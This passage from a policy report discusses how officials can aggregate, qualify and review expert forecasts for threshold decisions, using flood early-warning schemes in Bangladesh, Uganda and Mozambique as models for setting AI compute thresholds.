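Both methods also reduce the influence of a minority that may be right. In the earlier example of three answers of 1% and two of 90%, the trimmed mean is about 31% and the median is 1%. If the cut-off for acting is 10%, an official who relied on the median would do nothing.

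Disclosing forecasters' interests lets readers take them into account when judging the answers, or compare answers from people with and without a stake. RAND requires disclosure and screens its projects for conflicts of interest. Sarma and colleagues go further and want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Disclosure alone doesn't correct a bias, and it would add little in the EU pool, where everyone knows all the participants are AI companies. It also reduces anonymity, so some employees with useful knowledge might decline to take part.

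### Showing how far to trust a forecast

If forecasters publish the spread of their answers, an official can see whether reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the cut-off. *CERES* shows a range next to each estimate and flags regions where a small change in the model would alter the alert. Changing its coefficients by 20% moves four of 43 regions to a different tier. Users can therefore concentrate on those four, and the developer advises watching borderline areas as closely as those with the most serious alert.

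A rule can also account for the spread directly. Bradley and colleagues tested a tool based on how confident forecasters are and how much uncertainty a decision-maker will tolerate. They applied it to Cyclone Kenneth, which struck Mozambique in April 2019, and found that even fairly cautious users could have acted earlier than aid organisations did. The result is encouraging for decisions based on thin data, but a test on one cyclone that struck can't show how many false alarms the tool would raise.

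Publishing the reasons behind a forecast helps officials find mistaken assumptions, but it takes forecasters' time and could reveal confidential plans when companies contribute the forecasts. If the forecasts vary widely, a company could cite the lowest estimate and its critics the highest.

A scored track record shows how much weight to give forecasters. *CERES* has a public ledger of its results. According to PreventionWeb, researchers working with the Uganda Red Cross calculated false alarms from 21 years of flood forecasts and identified where, and at what probabilities, its staff could rely on the forecasts. A track record should list false alarms separately because they can make people ignore later warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) simulated this "cry wolf" effect over 1,000 years of floods.

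Forecasters can build a track record on AI benchmarks and training runs within a year or two, but building one on catastrophes would take far too long. Scoring also gives forecasters a reason to avoid difficult questions. When a warning leads to safeguards that work, the organisers will record the warning as a false alarm unless they also asked what would happen without the safeguards.

### Other evidence and review dates

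A second source can catch an error in the first. When flash floods threatened north-eastern Bangladesh in April 2026, WFP checked rainfall forecasts as well as river levels before acting, to reduce the risk of a false alarm. The Joint Research Centre study of benchmarks proposes a similar double check for AI models.

The result depends on whether a rule requires both sources to agree. By Hassan's counts, a scheme that paid only when the river reached both the readiness and activation levels would have had no false alarms since 1987, but would have missed three of the five floods. A scheme that paid when the river reached either level would have covered all five floods, with three false alarms. The second rule is usually better when the danger would do far more harm than the safeguard.

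Two sources are also less useful if one draws on the other or both rely on the same data. Bangladesh's flood centre consults GloFAS when it analyses trends, so an error in GloFAS could affect both stages. Two of the forecasts of models above a compute threshold share a database. An independent source costs more because someone has to collect new data or run new tests.

Fixed review dates limit how long a bad forecast can shape a rule. Even flood thresholds become outdated. In four of the five years to 2020, floods at Bahadurabad in Bangladesh passed the level that activates an anticipatory action scheme, although its designers had meant that level for rare events. Using only data since 1991 raises the estimate of a once-in-ten-years flood by 20 centimetres. The scheme was activated again in 2024, and OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) revised it with improved forecasting models.

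An AI threshold probably needs more frequent reviews than a flood scheme, because the largest training runs grow so quickly. California requires a review every year, while the EU requires an amendment only when necessary. Frequent reviews take up officials' time, make training runs harder to plan and give companies dates to lobby or time their announcements around. Capabilities could still jump suddenly the day after a review, so a fixed date works better if officials can also review the threshold early.
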